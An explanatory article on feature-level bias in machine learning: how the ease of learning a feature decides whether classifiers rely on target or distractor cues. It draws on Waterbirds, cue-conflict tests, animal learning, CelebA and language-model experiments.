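# Feature-level bias: how ease of learning decides which feature a classifier uses

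## What it means for a feature to be easier to learn

Feature-level bias is a learning system's tendency, when two properties of its input both predict the right answer, to rely on the one that is easier to learn. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) named it in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*. By then, psychologists had studied much the same tendency in children and animals for decades, and machine-learning researchers had encountered it under names such as spurious correlation and shortcut learning. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes a fragmented field in which separate groups work on the same problem under different terms.

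The survey's running example is Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to test classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water scenes (ocean or lake) or land scenes (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier has to label each picture "waterbird" (gulls, puffins, mallards and the like) or "landbird" (the rest). It can use two features, which are properties of the picture that help predict the label. The kind of bird is the target feature, the one people intend the classifier to use. The background is a distractor, a feature that usually goes with the label but that people don't want the classifier to use. In the training pictures, 95% of waterbirds are over water and 95% of landbirds are over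 land. Of the 4,795 training pictures, 56 show a waterbird on land and 184 show a landbird on water.

To see what a classifier does with a gull in a bamboo forest, Sagawa and colleagues took ResNet-50, a standard image network whose weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They then fine-tuned it, meaning they trained those weights further on the new task. Training uses gradient descent, in which the program measures how wrong the network's answers are on a batch of examples, works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, moves every weight a little that way, and repeats.

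After 300 passes through the training data, the network classified every training picture correctly. On new pictures, its accuracy averaged 97.3%, with the four combinations of bird and background weighted as in training, but it was only 60.0% on the worst combination. That combination must be one of the two in which bird and background disagree, because a 40% error rate on either of the common combinations would have pulled the average below 92%. Test examples like these, where target and distractor point to different labels, are called conflict items. After a single pass, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-combination accuracy was 6.7%, close to the 95% and 0% that a classifier using only the background would score. The network therefore seems to have learned the background first.

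### What a confounded training set leaves open

The 240 exceptions in Waterbirds matter more than their number suggests, because they are the only training pictures that a classifier relying on the background gets wrong. Researchers also use a version without them, which *AIM* (2025) describes as the most extreme form of the challenge. In that version, the bird and the background always agree. The training set is therefore confounded, meaning that a classifier can label every picture correctly by using the bird, the background, or any mixture of the two that gives the right answer when they agree. Adding more pictures of the same kind doesn't help, because all of these classifiers would label them correctly too.

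Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) argue in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that no training method can guarantee good results on conflict items from a confounded set alone, because someone who decides after training which feature counts as the right one can always choose the feature that the classifier did not adopt. They complain that papers claiming to have managed it usually assume extra information without admitting it. This information can be a few examples that break the pattern, or a sample from the setting where the classifier will work. If the model follows instructions, the information can also be given in words. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), for example, prompts Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both pictures and text, to name the type of bird and ignore the background.

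Without such help, the learner's architecture, starting weights and training procedure together determine which solutions it favours. Machine-learning researchers call this preference an inductive bias, and feature-level bias is one kind. It becomes a problem only when new pictures break the pattern of the old ones. While the pattern holds, the background predicts the label as well as the bird does. Mucsányi and colleagues note that many researchers credit deep learning's success on familiar data to its bias toward simple rules.

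### Predictivity, availability, decodability and reliance

"Easier to learn" can slide into several other claims about a feature, and much confusion in this literature comes from running them together.

A feature's predictivity is how often it agrees with the label in the training data. In ordinary Waterbirds, the background has a predictivity of 95% and the bird 100%; in the confounded version, both have 100%. Measuring predictivity doesn't require training a network.

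A feature's availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input, regardless of its predictivity, or how well it predicts the label. A forest background is easier to extract than the difference between a gull and a crow because the forest fills most of the picture, while that difference occupies a small patch. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) explicitly distinguished availability from predictivity. They found that networks classified the bird correctly on more of the conflict items when they shrank the Waterbirds backgrounds or removed their colour.

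A feature's decodability is how accurately a small classifier, called a probe, can predict the feature from a trained network's internal activations. To measure it, researchers freeze the network, record its activations, and train the probe, usually a linear one, on those activations. Reliance is how far the network's own decisions follow the feature, and researchers usually measure it with conflict items.

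A network can represent a feature but hardly use it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a small network from scratch to sort handwritten digits into five classes, with a different colour for each class. Its accuracy on the worst combination of digit and colour was 0.0%. They then kept the rest of the network fixed and trained only a new final layer, in effect a probe, on digits with random colours. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to 77.3%. The same kind of network reaches 94.5% when colour is unrelated to class throughout training, so the original training did some damage, but the network had still learned most of what it needed to tell the digits apart.

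Kirichenko and colleagues' Waterbirds results make it harder to infer a feature's ease of learning from a classifier's reliance on it. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on versions of the dataset in which bird and background agreed in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training pictures, and tested it both on full pictures and on birds against plain grey. They then swapped the roles, making the background the target and the bird the distractor. The figures are accuracies, in per cent, on the combination of bird and background where the model did worst.

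| Agreement in training | Name the bird, full picture | Name the bird, background removed | Name the background, full picture | Name the background, bird removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 | 77.4 | 93.1 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94 | 36.1 | 92.7 |

In the bottom row, the network scored below chance on birds against the wrong background after confounded training, but 94% once the background was removed, which is consistent with the background misleading it. A low score on conflict items shows that the distractor influences the network's answers, but not that the distractor was easier to learn than the target. If the background had been much easier for this network, the network should have named backgrounds well whichever bird was in front of them, and it did about as badly at that. Hermann and colleagues do conclude that the background is more available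 than the bird, because their networks (ResNet-18, a smaller relative) relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would. The two findings are in some tension. Perhaps ImageNet had already made birds easy for the larger network.

A study of feature-level bias needs a measure of ease that doesn't depend on which feature the classifier ends up using. Otherwise "classifiers use the easier feature" is true by definition. One option is to train a classifier on each feature separately and count the steps or examples it needs to learn that feature. The simplicity gap is the difference between the distractor and the target on the chosen measure.

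### Children, squirrels and mice

A child who hears an unfamiliar object called a "dax" also faces a confounded training set, because the word could refer to the object's shape, colour or texture. Landau, Smith and Jones reported in 1988 that young children tend to extend the new word to other things of the same shape. One explanation is that children learn to attend to shape by learning many names like "cup", which English speakers apply mostly on the basis of shape. If so, the preference comes partly from earlier learning, as a fine-tuned network's preferences may.

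The idea that cues compete came from research on animals. If an experimenter sounds a tone and flashes a light together before each shock, the animal often comes to respond strongly to one of them and weakly to the other, an effect called overshadowing. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* gives the example of a squirrel that finds fruit under a tree with a distinctive shape and, in season, a strong odour. The squirrel learns to recognise the tree by its odour, so it fails to recognise it out of season.

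Rescorla and Wagner proposed a rule in 1972 that accounts for this. The animal's prediction r̂ is the sum of the weights of all the cues present, and after each trial every one of those weights changes by

Δwᵢ = η xᵢ (r − r̂)

where r is what actually happened, xᵢ is 1 if cue i was present and 0 if not, and η sets the speed of learning. In the full model each cue also has a salience, which makes its weight change faster or slower. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* picks out the two principles at work: errors in prediction drive learning, and cues that appear together add up. Competition follows from the pair of them. Once the sum matches the outcome there is no error left, learning stops, and the cue that gained faster keeps the larger share. The rule is also gradient descent on squared error, as the textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* shows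 in a couple of lines, typically with weights that start at zero.

Salience in this model is a number chosen to make the predictions come out right, so it may be circular in the same way as "easier". In *Cortical recruitment determines learning dynamics and strategy*, Ceballo, Bourg and colleagues (2019) looked for a physical basis for it. They chose three sounds of equal intensity that mice detected equally well. A linear classifier could tell the sounds apart with high accuracy from recordings of the auditory cortex, but one sound set off at most half as much cortical activity as the others. When mice had to learn to stop licking at one sound of a pair, they learned more slowly if that sound set off less activity than the other. This held for all five pairs tried. When the researchers used light to drive patterns of activity in the cortex directly, the amount of activity determined which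 part of a compound the mice learned about and which part was overshadowed.

In some animal experiments, pairing a cue with a more salient one strengthened learning about the weaker cue rather than reducing it. *Category Relevance Attenuates Overshadowing in Human Predictive Learning* cites examples from taste aversion, fear and spatial learning. The Rescorla-Wagner rule can't produce this result when both cues start untrained, because the more salient cue only reduces the prediction error faster.

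### Two inputs and a linear model

Applied to two inputs of unequal size, the same arithmetic gives a case of feature-level bias that one can work through by hand. Let the label y be +1 or −1. A positive example has inputs a₁ and a₂, a negative one −a₁ and −a₂, so either input alone gives away the label. The model computes

f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and answers with the sign of f. Take sizes of 3 and 1. A perfect fit to the training data requires 3w₁ + w₂ = 1, and infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy that. The pair (⅓, 0) uses only the first input, and the pair (0, 1) only the second. Give them a conflict item, with inputs 3 and −1, and they output +1 and −1 respectively, although both have a training error of exactly zero.

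Gradient descent on squared error picks out one pair. Each step changes the weights by

Δwᵢ = η (y − f) xᵢ

On a training example xᵢ equals y·aᵢ, so f equals y(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂). Since y² = 1, the label drops out:

Δwᵢ = η (1 − w₁a₁ − w₂a₂) aᵢ

The bracket is the same for both weights. They therefore grow in the ratio a₁ to a₂ at every step and, having started from zero, always stand in that ratio. Growth stops when the bracket reaches zero, which happens at

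wᵢ = aᵢ / (a₁² + a₂²)

Now present a conflict item with inputs a₁ and −a₂. The output is

f = (a₁² − a₂²) / (a₁² + a₂²)

| Sizes | Final weights | Output on the conflict item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 |
| 1.1 and 1 | 0.50 and 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.40 and 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.30 and 0.10 | 0.80 |

The squares appear because a larger input gets a larger weight, which then multiplies that larger input. In every row but the first, the larger feature determines the sign, however small the gap in size, and the gap affects only the margin. If the smaller feature is the target, accuracy on conflict items is 0% at sizes of 1.1 and 1, just as it is at 3 and 1. Real inputs are noisy, and noise would reverse a margin of 0.1 far more often than one of 0.8, so with real data, reliance on the larger feature should rise gradually with the gap instead of jumping.

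A larger feature is also easier to learn in the ordinary sense. When the model trains on a single feature of size a, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηa², where η is the learning rate. With η at 0.05, ten steps leave 0.3% of the error for a feature of size 3 and 60% for a feature of size 1. The argument isn't circular, because how fast the model learns each feature alone predicts which one it will rely on when they appear together. The quantity a² corresponds to what Rescorla and Wagner call salience.

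The result depends on the starting weights. If the feature of size 3 starts with a weight of 0 and the feature of size 1 starts with a weight of 1, the predictions are already perfect. The bracket is then zero, so neither weight changes and the smaller feature decides every conflict item. Psychologists call the equivalent effect in animals blocking. An animal that already predicts a shock from a tone learns little about a light added later. Fine-tuning raises the same issue because the network starts with weights from its earlier training.

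The result also depends on the two features agreeing on every training example. If they sometimes disagree, there is usually one best pair of weights, and making one input larger only shrinks its final weight in proportion. That is probably why Hermann and colleagues, whose training data contained disagreements, found linear models relatively unbiased and only nonlinear ones clearly biased.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that the last step of a deep network on Waterbirds is close to a sum of two parts, though the network as a whole is far more complex. The network's raw score for a bird on plain grey plus its score for the background alone was a good approximation of its score for the combined picture. For a gull in a bamboo forest, the two scores can have opposite signs, and the one with the larger magnitude then decides the answer.

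## The cue-conflict test that measures feature-level bias

Dasgupta and colleagues wanted a measure of feature-level bias that would work on any classifier, even one whose internal workings nobody understands. They borrowed the design from experiments on how people learn categories. A learner studies some labelled objects and then labels a new one, whose combination of features never occurred in training. The test object stays the same while the training set changes.

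### Three training sets and one test object

Suppose that every object is either green or purple and either a diamond or a circle. Green objects have the made-up name "dax" and purple objects the name "fep", so colour is the target and shape is the distractor. Two features with two values each give a grid of four cells. The test object comes from the green-circle cell, which every training set leaves out. The three training conditions fill the other cells in different proportions:

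| Condition | Green diamond ("dax") | Purple diamond ("fep") | Purple circle ("fep") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Zero shot | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Partial exposure | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The total number of examples is the same in all three, so none of them has an advantage in sheer quantity.

In the cue-conflict condition, every dax in the training set is a green diamond and every fep is a purple circle, so colour and shape are confounded. The green circle is a conflict item because it has the colour of a dax and the shape of a fep. The condition's name is slightly misleading, since the cues conflict only in the test. Dasgupta and colleagues expected people to answer "fep", because young children tend to extend new words by shape. They did not run the experiment on people, so the human answers in their paper are predictions.

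In the zero-shot condition, the training set contains only diamonds. Shape can't predict the label, so a learner that classifies the training set correctly must have learned colour. The green circle then tests whether it can apply what it learned to an unfamiliar shape. This is a baseline, because a classifier that fails here may simply have learned colour badly.

Partial exposure adds purple circles. Shape alone no longer fits the data, since some diamonds are daxes and others are feps, but at least two rules using colour still do: "green objects are daxes" and "green diamonds are daxes and everything else is a fep". The green circle is a dax under the first rule and a fep under the second. A rule-based learner, in Dasgupta and colleagues' terms, uses as few features as the data require and answers "dax". An exemplar-based learner compares the new object with the training examples on all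 its features. The green circle shares its colour with the daxes and its shape with some of the feps, so this learner has no reason to prefer either name.

### Feature-level bias and exemplar propensity

The formula for feature-level bias needs only the cue-conflict condition:

feature-level bias = A(cue conflict) − 0.5

Here A is the average accuracy on the held-out cell, where the target gives the correct answer. With two possible labels, a classifier that always follows the target has a bias of +0.5, and one that always follows the distractor has a bias of −0.5. A negative value means that the classifier followed the distractor more often than the target. Swapping the roles of the target and the distractor changes the sign of the bias, because the training objects and the test object stay the same and only the definition of a correct answer changes.

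A value of zero is harder to interpret because it could come from a classifier that weighs both features equally, or from twenty training runs, ten of which followed colour and ten shape.

The second measure compares the other two conditions:

exemplar propensity = A(zero shot) − A(partial exposure)

Exemplar propensity is zero for a rule-based learner, because the purple circles don't change the rule that colour decides the name. The more the extra examples reduce accuracy on the green circle, the higher it is.

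Researchers need both numbers because either feature-level bias or exemplar propensity can cause mistakes on conflict items. Dasgupta and colleagues imagine a person who answers "fep" after cue-conflict training but "dax" after partial exposure. This person has a feature-level bias of −0.5 and an exemplar propensity of zero. They strongly prefer shape, but the preference disappears as soon as one diamond turns out to be a fep. A learner that compares whole objects and prefers no feature has a feature-level bias of zero and an exemplar propensity of 0.5. Neither habit is always a fault. Circles might follow different rules from diamonds, for example, in which case the exemplar-based learner would be right to hesitate.

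As a check, Dasgupta and colleagues began with points in a plane. The horizontal position was the target and the vertical position the distractor, and both had the same spread and separation. Neither was easier to learn, so accuracy after cue-conflict training should have been at chance, and it was. Exemplar propensity was zero for a linear logistic regression, which classifies by a weighted sum of the two positions, and high for a Gaussian process, which predicts from nearby training points. A small neural network fell in between. Adding the product of the two positions as an input made the logistic regression partly exemplar-based, and a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero removed this effect.

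### The word "film" against sentiment

For a test on real text, the researchers used film reviews from IMDb, which a classifier has to label positive or negative. They needed a distractor that was unrelated to sentiment in the full collection, so that they could create the relation themselves by choosing which reviews to include. They chose the word "film", which occurs in about half of the reviews, and no more often in positive than in negative ones.

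In cue-conflict training, "film" appeared in every review of one sentiment and in none of the other. The classifier was an LSTM, a network that processes text word by word, with only 20 hidden units. Its accuracy was 19.7% on the held-out reviews, which contained "film" but had the opposite sentiment from the "film" reviews in training. It followed the word rather than the sentiment about four times out of five, which gives a feature-level bias of −0.3.

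After zero-shot training, on reviews that never contained "film", the network classified 84% of the held-out reviews correctly, so it could learn sentiment. After partial exposure, it classified only 30.1% correctly. The difference gives an exemplar propensity of 0.54.

This last result is odd because the partial-exposure reviews include plain evidence against relying on the word "film". A classifier that looked only for the word would label 75% of them correctly, while one that used sentiment could in principle label them all correctly. Dasgupta and colleagues also dropped any model with less than 80% accuracy on validation reviews, so the remaining models had presumably learned something about sentiment. Those models may have learned the textual version of "green diamonds are daxes and everything else is a fep", labeling reviews by sentiment when "film" is absent and by the word when it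 is present.

A single pair of features can't show how much of the 0.54 comes from a general tendency to use every available feature and how much comes from one word being very easy to learn. Separating the two takes several pairs with different feature-level biases, including some with none.

### Six pairs of features in photographs of faces

CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, provides such pairs because each face has 40 yes-or-no labels. Dasgupta and colleagues selected six combinations of target and distractor that divide the pictures fairly evenly. In four of them, the target was "male" and the distractor was an open mouth, high cheekbones, blond hair or arched eyebrows. The fifth had an open mouth as the target and "male" as the distractor, and the sixth had lipstick as the target and an open mouth as the distractor. Because the fifth swaps the roles in one of the first four,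 the six combinations give five separate comparisons for feature-level bias.

The biases varied widely. Classifiers clearly favored "male" over high cheekbones, but their bias between lipstick and an open mouth was close to zero.

For each pair, the researchers trained ResNets with depths of 10, 18 and 34 layers and widths of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, with 30 runs for each of the 18 sizes. They kept the runs that reached at least 75% accuracy on validation pictures from the cells used in training. Each pair's bias was consistent across depths and widths, even though the larger networks could presumably have learned the harder feature as well. All these networks share one basic design, however, and size does affect the bias in some other models.

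Exemplar propensity was not clearly negative for any pair. Adding partial-exposure pictures either lowered accuracy on the held-out cell or left it about the same. Exemplar propensity also depended on the pair. It was linearly related to feature-level bias when Dasgupta and colleagues put both measures on a log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The line they fitted to predict exemplar propensity from feature-level bias had a positive intercept, so it predicts some exemplar propensity even when feature-level bias is zero.

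That intercept is Dasgupta and colleagues' main reason for treating the two as separate biases. If partial exposure hurt accuracy only because the distractor was easier to learn, accuracy should not drop when the two features are equally easy. The regression has only six points, two of them from the same pair of features, so the exact slope and intercept deserve little weight. But they also found positive exemplar propensity in pairs with no feature-level bias, which is more direct evidence that the two biases are separate.

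### Why a single correlation figure does not predict behaviour

Researchers often summarise a training set by the correlation between target and distractor. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that this figure loses too much information. Let π₀ be the share of examples with the distractor among those without the target, and π₁ the share among those with the target. When the two classes are the same size, the strength of the correlation is

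ρ = ½(π₀ − π₁) / √(β(1 − β)), where β = ½(π₀ + π₁)

Networks can behave differently even when their training sets have the same correlation ρ. Partial exposure (π₀ = 0.5, π₁ = 0) and a mixture with π₀ = 0.825 and π₁ = 0.25 both have ρ = 0.58. On CelebA, networks trained on the mixture did about as well on the critical cell as zero-shot networks, while those trained with partial exposure did worse.

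A weakness of this comparison, though, is that the second training set includes pictures from the cell that partial exposure leaves empty. With π₁ at 0.25, a quarter of the examples with the target also have the distractor, so the improvement is not surprising. The result does show that you may not be able to tell from a correlation figure whether a combination is missing altogether. It is weaker evidence for Dasgupta and colleagues' further claim that the drop after partial exposure reflects a distinct exemplar bias and not ordinary sensitivity to correlation. The points-in-a-plane version offers a fairer comparison, because the first alternative mixture they tried had a π₁ of only 0.01. Accuracy was still much closer to the zero-shot level.

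Missing combinations also occur naturally. CelebA has many pictures of blond women but few of blond men, so a network trained to recognise men can learn to treat blond hair as a sign of a woman. Dasgupta and colleagues compared a partial-exposure training set with one from which they discarded a neighbouring group. The figures are for the smallest ResNet they trained, with depth 10 and width 2.

| Label to predict | Group discarded | Accuracy on blond men with the group | Accuracy on blond men without it |
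|---|---|---|---|
| Male or not | Blond women | 60.2% | 75.1% |
| Blond or not | Men without blond hair | 49.8% | 68.2% |

In the second row, the better network had trained on no pictures of men. The omitted pictures were correctly labelled, and a classifier that used only hair colour could have fitted them without changing its rule. But including them made sex informative about hair colour, and accuracy on blond men fell to chance. Adding varied data can therefore hurt a group if the added data doesn't include that group's own combination of features. Leaving data out is not a general recipe for fairness, though, since a network trained without blond women may well do worse on them.

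### The same test on language models

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, an early large language model, without changing its weights. They gave it prompts with 16 labelled examples in which two features predicted the labels equally well, followed by a conflict item. When sentiment competed with the presence of a word such as "food", GPT-3 generally followed sentiment, the opposite of the LSTM's result. The LSTM had to learn from scratch what makes a review positive, whereas GPT-3 had already been trained on a great deal of text.

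The two experiments use different words and numbers of examples as well as different models. Still, the reversal fits the earlier point about starting weights, because how easy a feature is to learn depends on the learner as well as the feature. Spotting a word takes less computation than judging a review, but for a model that already represents sentiment, sentiment may be at least as easy to pick up from 16 examples.

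Si and colleagues also used equal numbers of both kinds of conflict item, while the formula for feature-level bias uses only one kind. If a classifier favoured one label whenever an input looked unusual, that preference could distort the formula's result. Using both kinds equally cancels it out.

They then tried to push the models towards the distractor, the feature that lost. A version of GPT-3 further trained to follow instructions chose the distractor on an average of 30.5% of conflict items across the datasets. A written instruction to use the distractor raised that to 54.7%, and adding an explanation to each example raised it to 64.3%. Replacing some of the examples with ones whose labels matched only the distractor raised it to 51.6%, slightly less than the written instruction did. Even with this help, the model followed its preferred feature on a large share of the items.

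*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) applied the partial-exposure test to transformers, the kind of network behind language models. The synthetic stimuli had two features built in exactly the same way, to exclude any feature-level bias. Transformers gave entirely rule-based answers when they had learned the labels through training, which stored them in the weights, but entirely exemplar-based answers when the labelled examples were in the prompt. Exemplar propensity is therefore not a fixed property of an architecture. Extra training on sequences that required a rule made the answers from prompts rule-based as well.

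When Chan and colleagues tested a language model with 70 billion parameters, they could no longer assume that it favoured neither feature. They described the objects in colour and shape words and first ran a control in which both features predicted the labels equally well. The model preferred colour, whereas children usually prefer shape. They then measured how far partial exposure shifted the model's answers from this baseline, and found that the model was partly rule-based for both features. Without the control, they would have mistaken the preference for colour for rule-based behaviour whenever colour was the target feature.

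### Ease inferred from the outcome

None of these tests measures ease of learning separately, so the argument is circular. The tests show which feature the classifier uses, and Dasgupta and colleagues infer that this feature was easier to learn. Hardly anyone would dispute that "film" is easier to learn than sentiment, but there is little evidence besides the result itself for whether "male" or high cheekbones is easier.

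The zero-shot condition could measure how easy the target feature is to learn, since it trains a classifier on the target while the distractor stays constant. Swapping the roles would measure this for the distractor. But the formulas use only the final accuracy, which doesn't distinguish a feature learned in a hundred steps from one learned in ten thousand. Other studies measure ease of learning separately, for instance as a number of bits.

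The test also doesn't measure how a classifier uses the features when they agree. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that conflict tests on pictures measure which cue dominates when two disagree, while ordinary recognition may depend on both. A bias of −0.3 on IMDb therefore doesn't mean that sentiment contributed nothing to the LSTM's answers on ordinary inputs.

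Dasgupta and colleagues don't explain what causes the bias. In the slides for their conference talk, they leave it to future work to find out which components of deep-learning systems control either bias. The CelebA results are evidence against network size as the cause, at least for ResNets.

### People and networks learning the same categories

An experiment on people comes closer to separating the learning of a feature from its later use. In *From simple to complex*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 87 people to sort pictures of bees into good and bad. The bees differed in wing length, body pattern and number of legs, giving eight possible bees. A rule based on one feature did better than chance, but no such rule classified all eight correctly. People saw the full set 48 times, with feedback after each answer. A small neural network with 20 hidden units learned the same categories.

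People and networks both learned the bees that fitted the simple rules before the ones that didn't. The researchers also estimated which labelling rule each person was using at each moment, and counted how often changing a single feature of a bee would change its label under that rule. By this measure, too, both moved from simpler rules to more complex ones.

Afterwards, people classified bees with one feature hidden and received no feedback. Rubruck and colleagues analysed the 20 people who had learned a particular labelling well, one for which any of the three features could have served as the first simple rule. The more a person's answers during learning had followed a given feature, the more that person relied on it later. Because learning was measured before the test, this finding is less circular than an inference from the test alone, but it is still a correlation among 20 people. It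 also shows that early habits persist, but the preferred feature may not have been easier, since a person might have started with wings by chance. And when one feature of a bee is hidden, the remaining cues don't necessarily disagree.

A larger follow-up, *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), included conflict between features in the training itself. One feature gave the right label for six of eight imaginary bugs and the wrong label for the other two. People who saw the bugs in random order were only 44% accurate on the two exceptions in the first block of trials, significantly below chance, because they were applying the simple rule where it didn't hold. Networks trained on the same sequences also fell below chance on the exceptions in all 63 cases, though most later recovered.

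The order of the examples affected how many people used the full solution rather than the simple rule at the final test. With random order, 44.4% used the full solution. The share was 65.3% when the exceptions were absent at first and then gradually became more common, and only 19.4% when that order was reversed, although everyone saw each bug equally often overall.

In a second experiment, with 1,027 people, some participants first sorted a different set of bugs by a single feature, and others by a combination of two. On the new bugs, the group with single-feature practice showed a larger gap between rule-following bugs and exceptions. Networks given the same prior training behaved similarly. After single-feature practice, their internal activations for all eight bugs varied along essentially one dimension and kept little trace of the features needed to tell the exceptions apart, which may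 explain the larger gap.

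## Colour, shape and texture that all predict the label

The cue-conflict test measures ease of learning indirectly, by which feature the trained classifier uses. To find a measure available before the network is trained, Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained probes on the activations of networks with random weights and recorded how accurately each feature could be decoded.

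A probe can decode features such as colour from a network with random weights because those weights transform an image without erasing the information in it. Red and blue objects still produce different activations, which the probe can learn to tell apart.

### Decodability before and after training

For their main experiments, Hermann and Lampinen built Trifeature, a collection of pictures that each show one object with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They drew each of the 1,000 combinations 100 times, varying the position and angle, for a total of 100,000 pictures. They used two image networks, ResNet-50 and the older, simpler AlexNet. Each network had to distinguish seven values of a feature, so a probe that guessed at random would be right 14.3% of the time.

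They trained the probes on pictures in which colour, shape and texture varied independently, so that a probe for shape couldn't simply read colour.

In both untrained networks, colour was the most decodable feature, followed by shape and then texture, and all three were well above chance. Probes decoded colour perfectly from ResNet-50 and from AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on confounded datasets. In some, shape and colour always agreed, and in others, shape and texture did. The remaining feature was unrelated to the label. In both architectures, colour was more decodable than shape after training, and shape was more decodable than texture, the same order as before training.

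Training sometimes made the losing feature less decodable than it had been in the random network, even though that feature predicted every label. This happened to shape in two of AlexNet's layers when colour also predicted the label, and to texture in one layer when shape did. Training also made features unrelated to the label less decodable.

Decodability before training therefore predicted the winner of both contests without circularity. But there were only two contests, and random guessing would predict both correctly a quarter of the time. Colour never competed with texture. Part of the agreement could also come from a head start, since colour was at or near 100% decodable from the beginning, although a head start alone would not make shape less decodable. The Trifeature results also measure decodability, not how much the classifier relies on each feature.

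### An easy feature against an XOR

A smaller experiment in the same paper did measure reliance. Each input was a string of 32 ones and zeros. Half of the string carried an easy feature, which a weighted sum of the inputs can compute. The other half carried an XOR, which is true when exactly one of two positions holds a 1. Neither position alone correlates with the answer, so no weighted sum can compute an XOR, and the network needs a hidden layer to combine the two positions.

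Hermann and Lampinen fixed the XOR feature's predictivity at 90% and varied the easy feature's predictivity from 50% to 100%. They trained a five-layer network on 256 examples, then tested it on data in which only one of the two features still predicted the label.

When the easy feature had low predictivity, the network relied on the XOR, so 256 examples were enough to learn it. But when the easy feature predicted the label 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the XOR, which predicted the label 90% of the time. At those values the two features disagree on 26% of examples, and the XOR is right on 69% of these.

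Probes could reliably decode the XOR only from networks that used it. The supplement to *What shapes feature representations?* rules out the explanation that the other networks had stored the XOR in a form a linear probe couldn't read. A nonlinear probe given eight times as many examples as the network was trained on did little better. Probes could still recover the value of a single input position with about 80% accuracy, so these networks had kept much of the information needed to compute the XOR but had not combined it.

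How well each feature could be decoded before training also fits these results. In the untrained network, probes decoded the easy feature with about 75% accuracy and the XOR at chance. Even when the easy feature's predictivity was only 65%, the network learned it first, and its influence then declined as the network learned the XOR.

### Four cues in drawings and three in faces

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) had more features compete at once and tested how much networks relied on each. For example, three colours and three shapes form a three-by-three grid of combinations. The training set contains only the diagonal, where each colour goes with one shape. The test set covers the whole grid, and the researchers score the same answers twice, once with colour as the correct answer and once with shape. A network that always follows colour scores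 100% on colour and exactly one third on shape. Each additional cue adds a dimension to the grid.

They applied this design to DSprites, a set of small drawings of simple shapes, which they recoloured to vary in colour as well as scale, shape and orientation. They also used UTKFace, a set of face photographs labelled with age, gender and ethnicity. They trained three networks on each dataset: a plain feedforward network, a 20-layer ResNet and a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and processes them as a sequence. They trained each network from ten random starting points.

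On the drawings, all three architectures relied most on colour, with accuracy near 100%. The feedforward network and the transformer scored one third on every other feature. The ResNet also relied to a lesser extent on scale, shape and orientation, in that order.

The preference was weaker for faces. All three architectures relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no single cue dominated. The networks classified every face of the familiar kind correctly, which the three cues together did not fully explain, so they probably also used some unlabelled property. Scimeca and colleagues interpret the result as a preference for skin colour. That is plausible given the results for the drawings, but they did not vary skin colour separately from the other facial features that go with ethnicity.

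When the cue that the classifiers preferred was removed, they relied on the next one instead, which was scale in the drawings and gender in the faces. Removing one distractor therefore doesn't necessarily make the target the easiest feature to learn.

### Do simple solutions fill more of the weight space?

Scimeca and colleagues explain the order of preference by how much of weight space each kind of solution fills. Weight space has one dimension per weight, so each point in it is one possible setting of the network's weights. At some of the points that fit the confounded training set, the network classifies by colour, and at others it classifies by shape. If the colour points fill far more of the space, training is more likely to end at one of them.

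They base this on a theoretical result about networks with random weights. The probability that such a network computes a particular function f has an approximate upper limit:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants, with a > 0. The upper bound shrinks exponentially as the description gets longer, so complex functions must be rare. The formula alone doesn't guarantee that any given simple function is common.

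Ordinary training almost never produced solutions that used the losing cues, so the researchers made some for comparison by training on the whole grid with the losing cue as the label. They then looked at the loss, a measure of the network's error, for nearby settings of the weights. Around colour solutions, the loss rose slowly in the directions they plotted, forming a wide, flat valley. The valley was narrower around orientation solutions. The difference between ethnicity and age solutions was slight.

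Next they measured each solution's basin of attraction, the region from which training leads back to the same cue. They pushed the weights a random distance from a solution, retrained on the diagonal set, and checked which cue the network used. Networks that started near a colour solution returned to colour even after large pushes, while those that started near shape, scale or orientation solutions drifted to colour as the pushes grew.

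Finally, they estimated how complex each cue is by finding the smallest ResNet that could memorise its labels with less than 1% error.

| Cue in the drawings | Parameters in the smallest network | Order of preference (ResNet) | Order of basin size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

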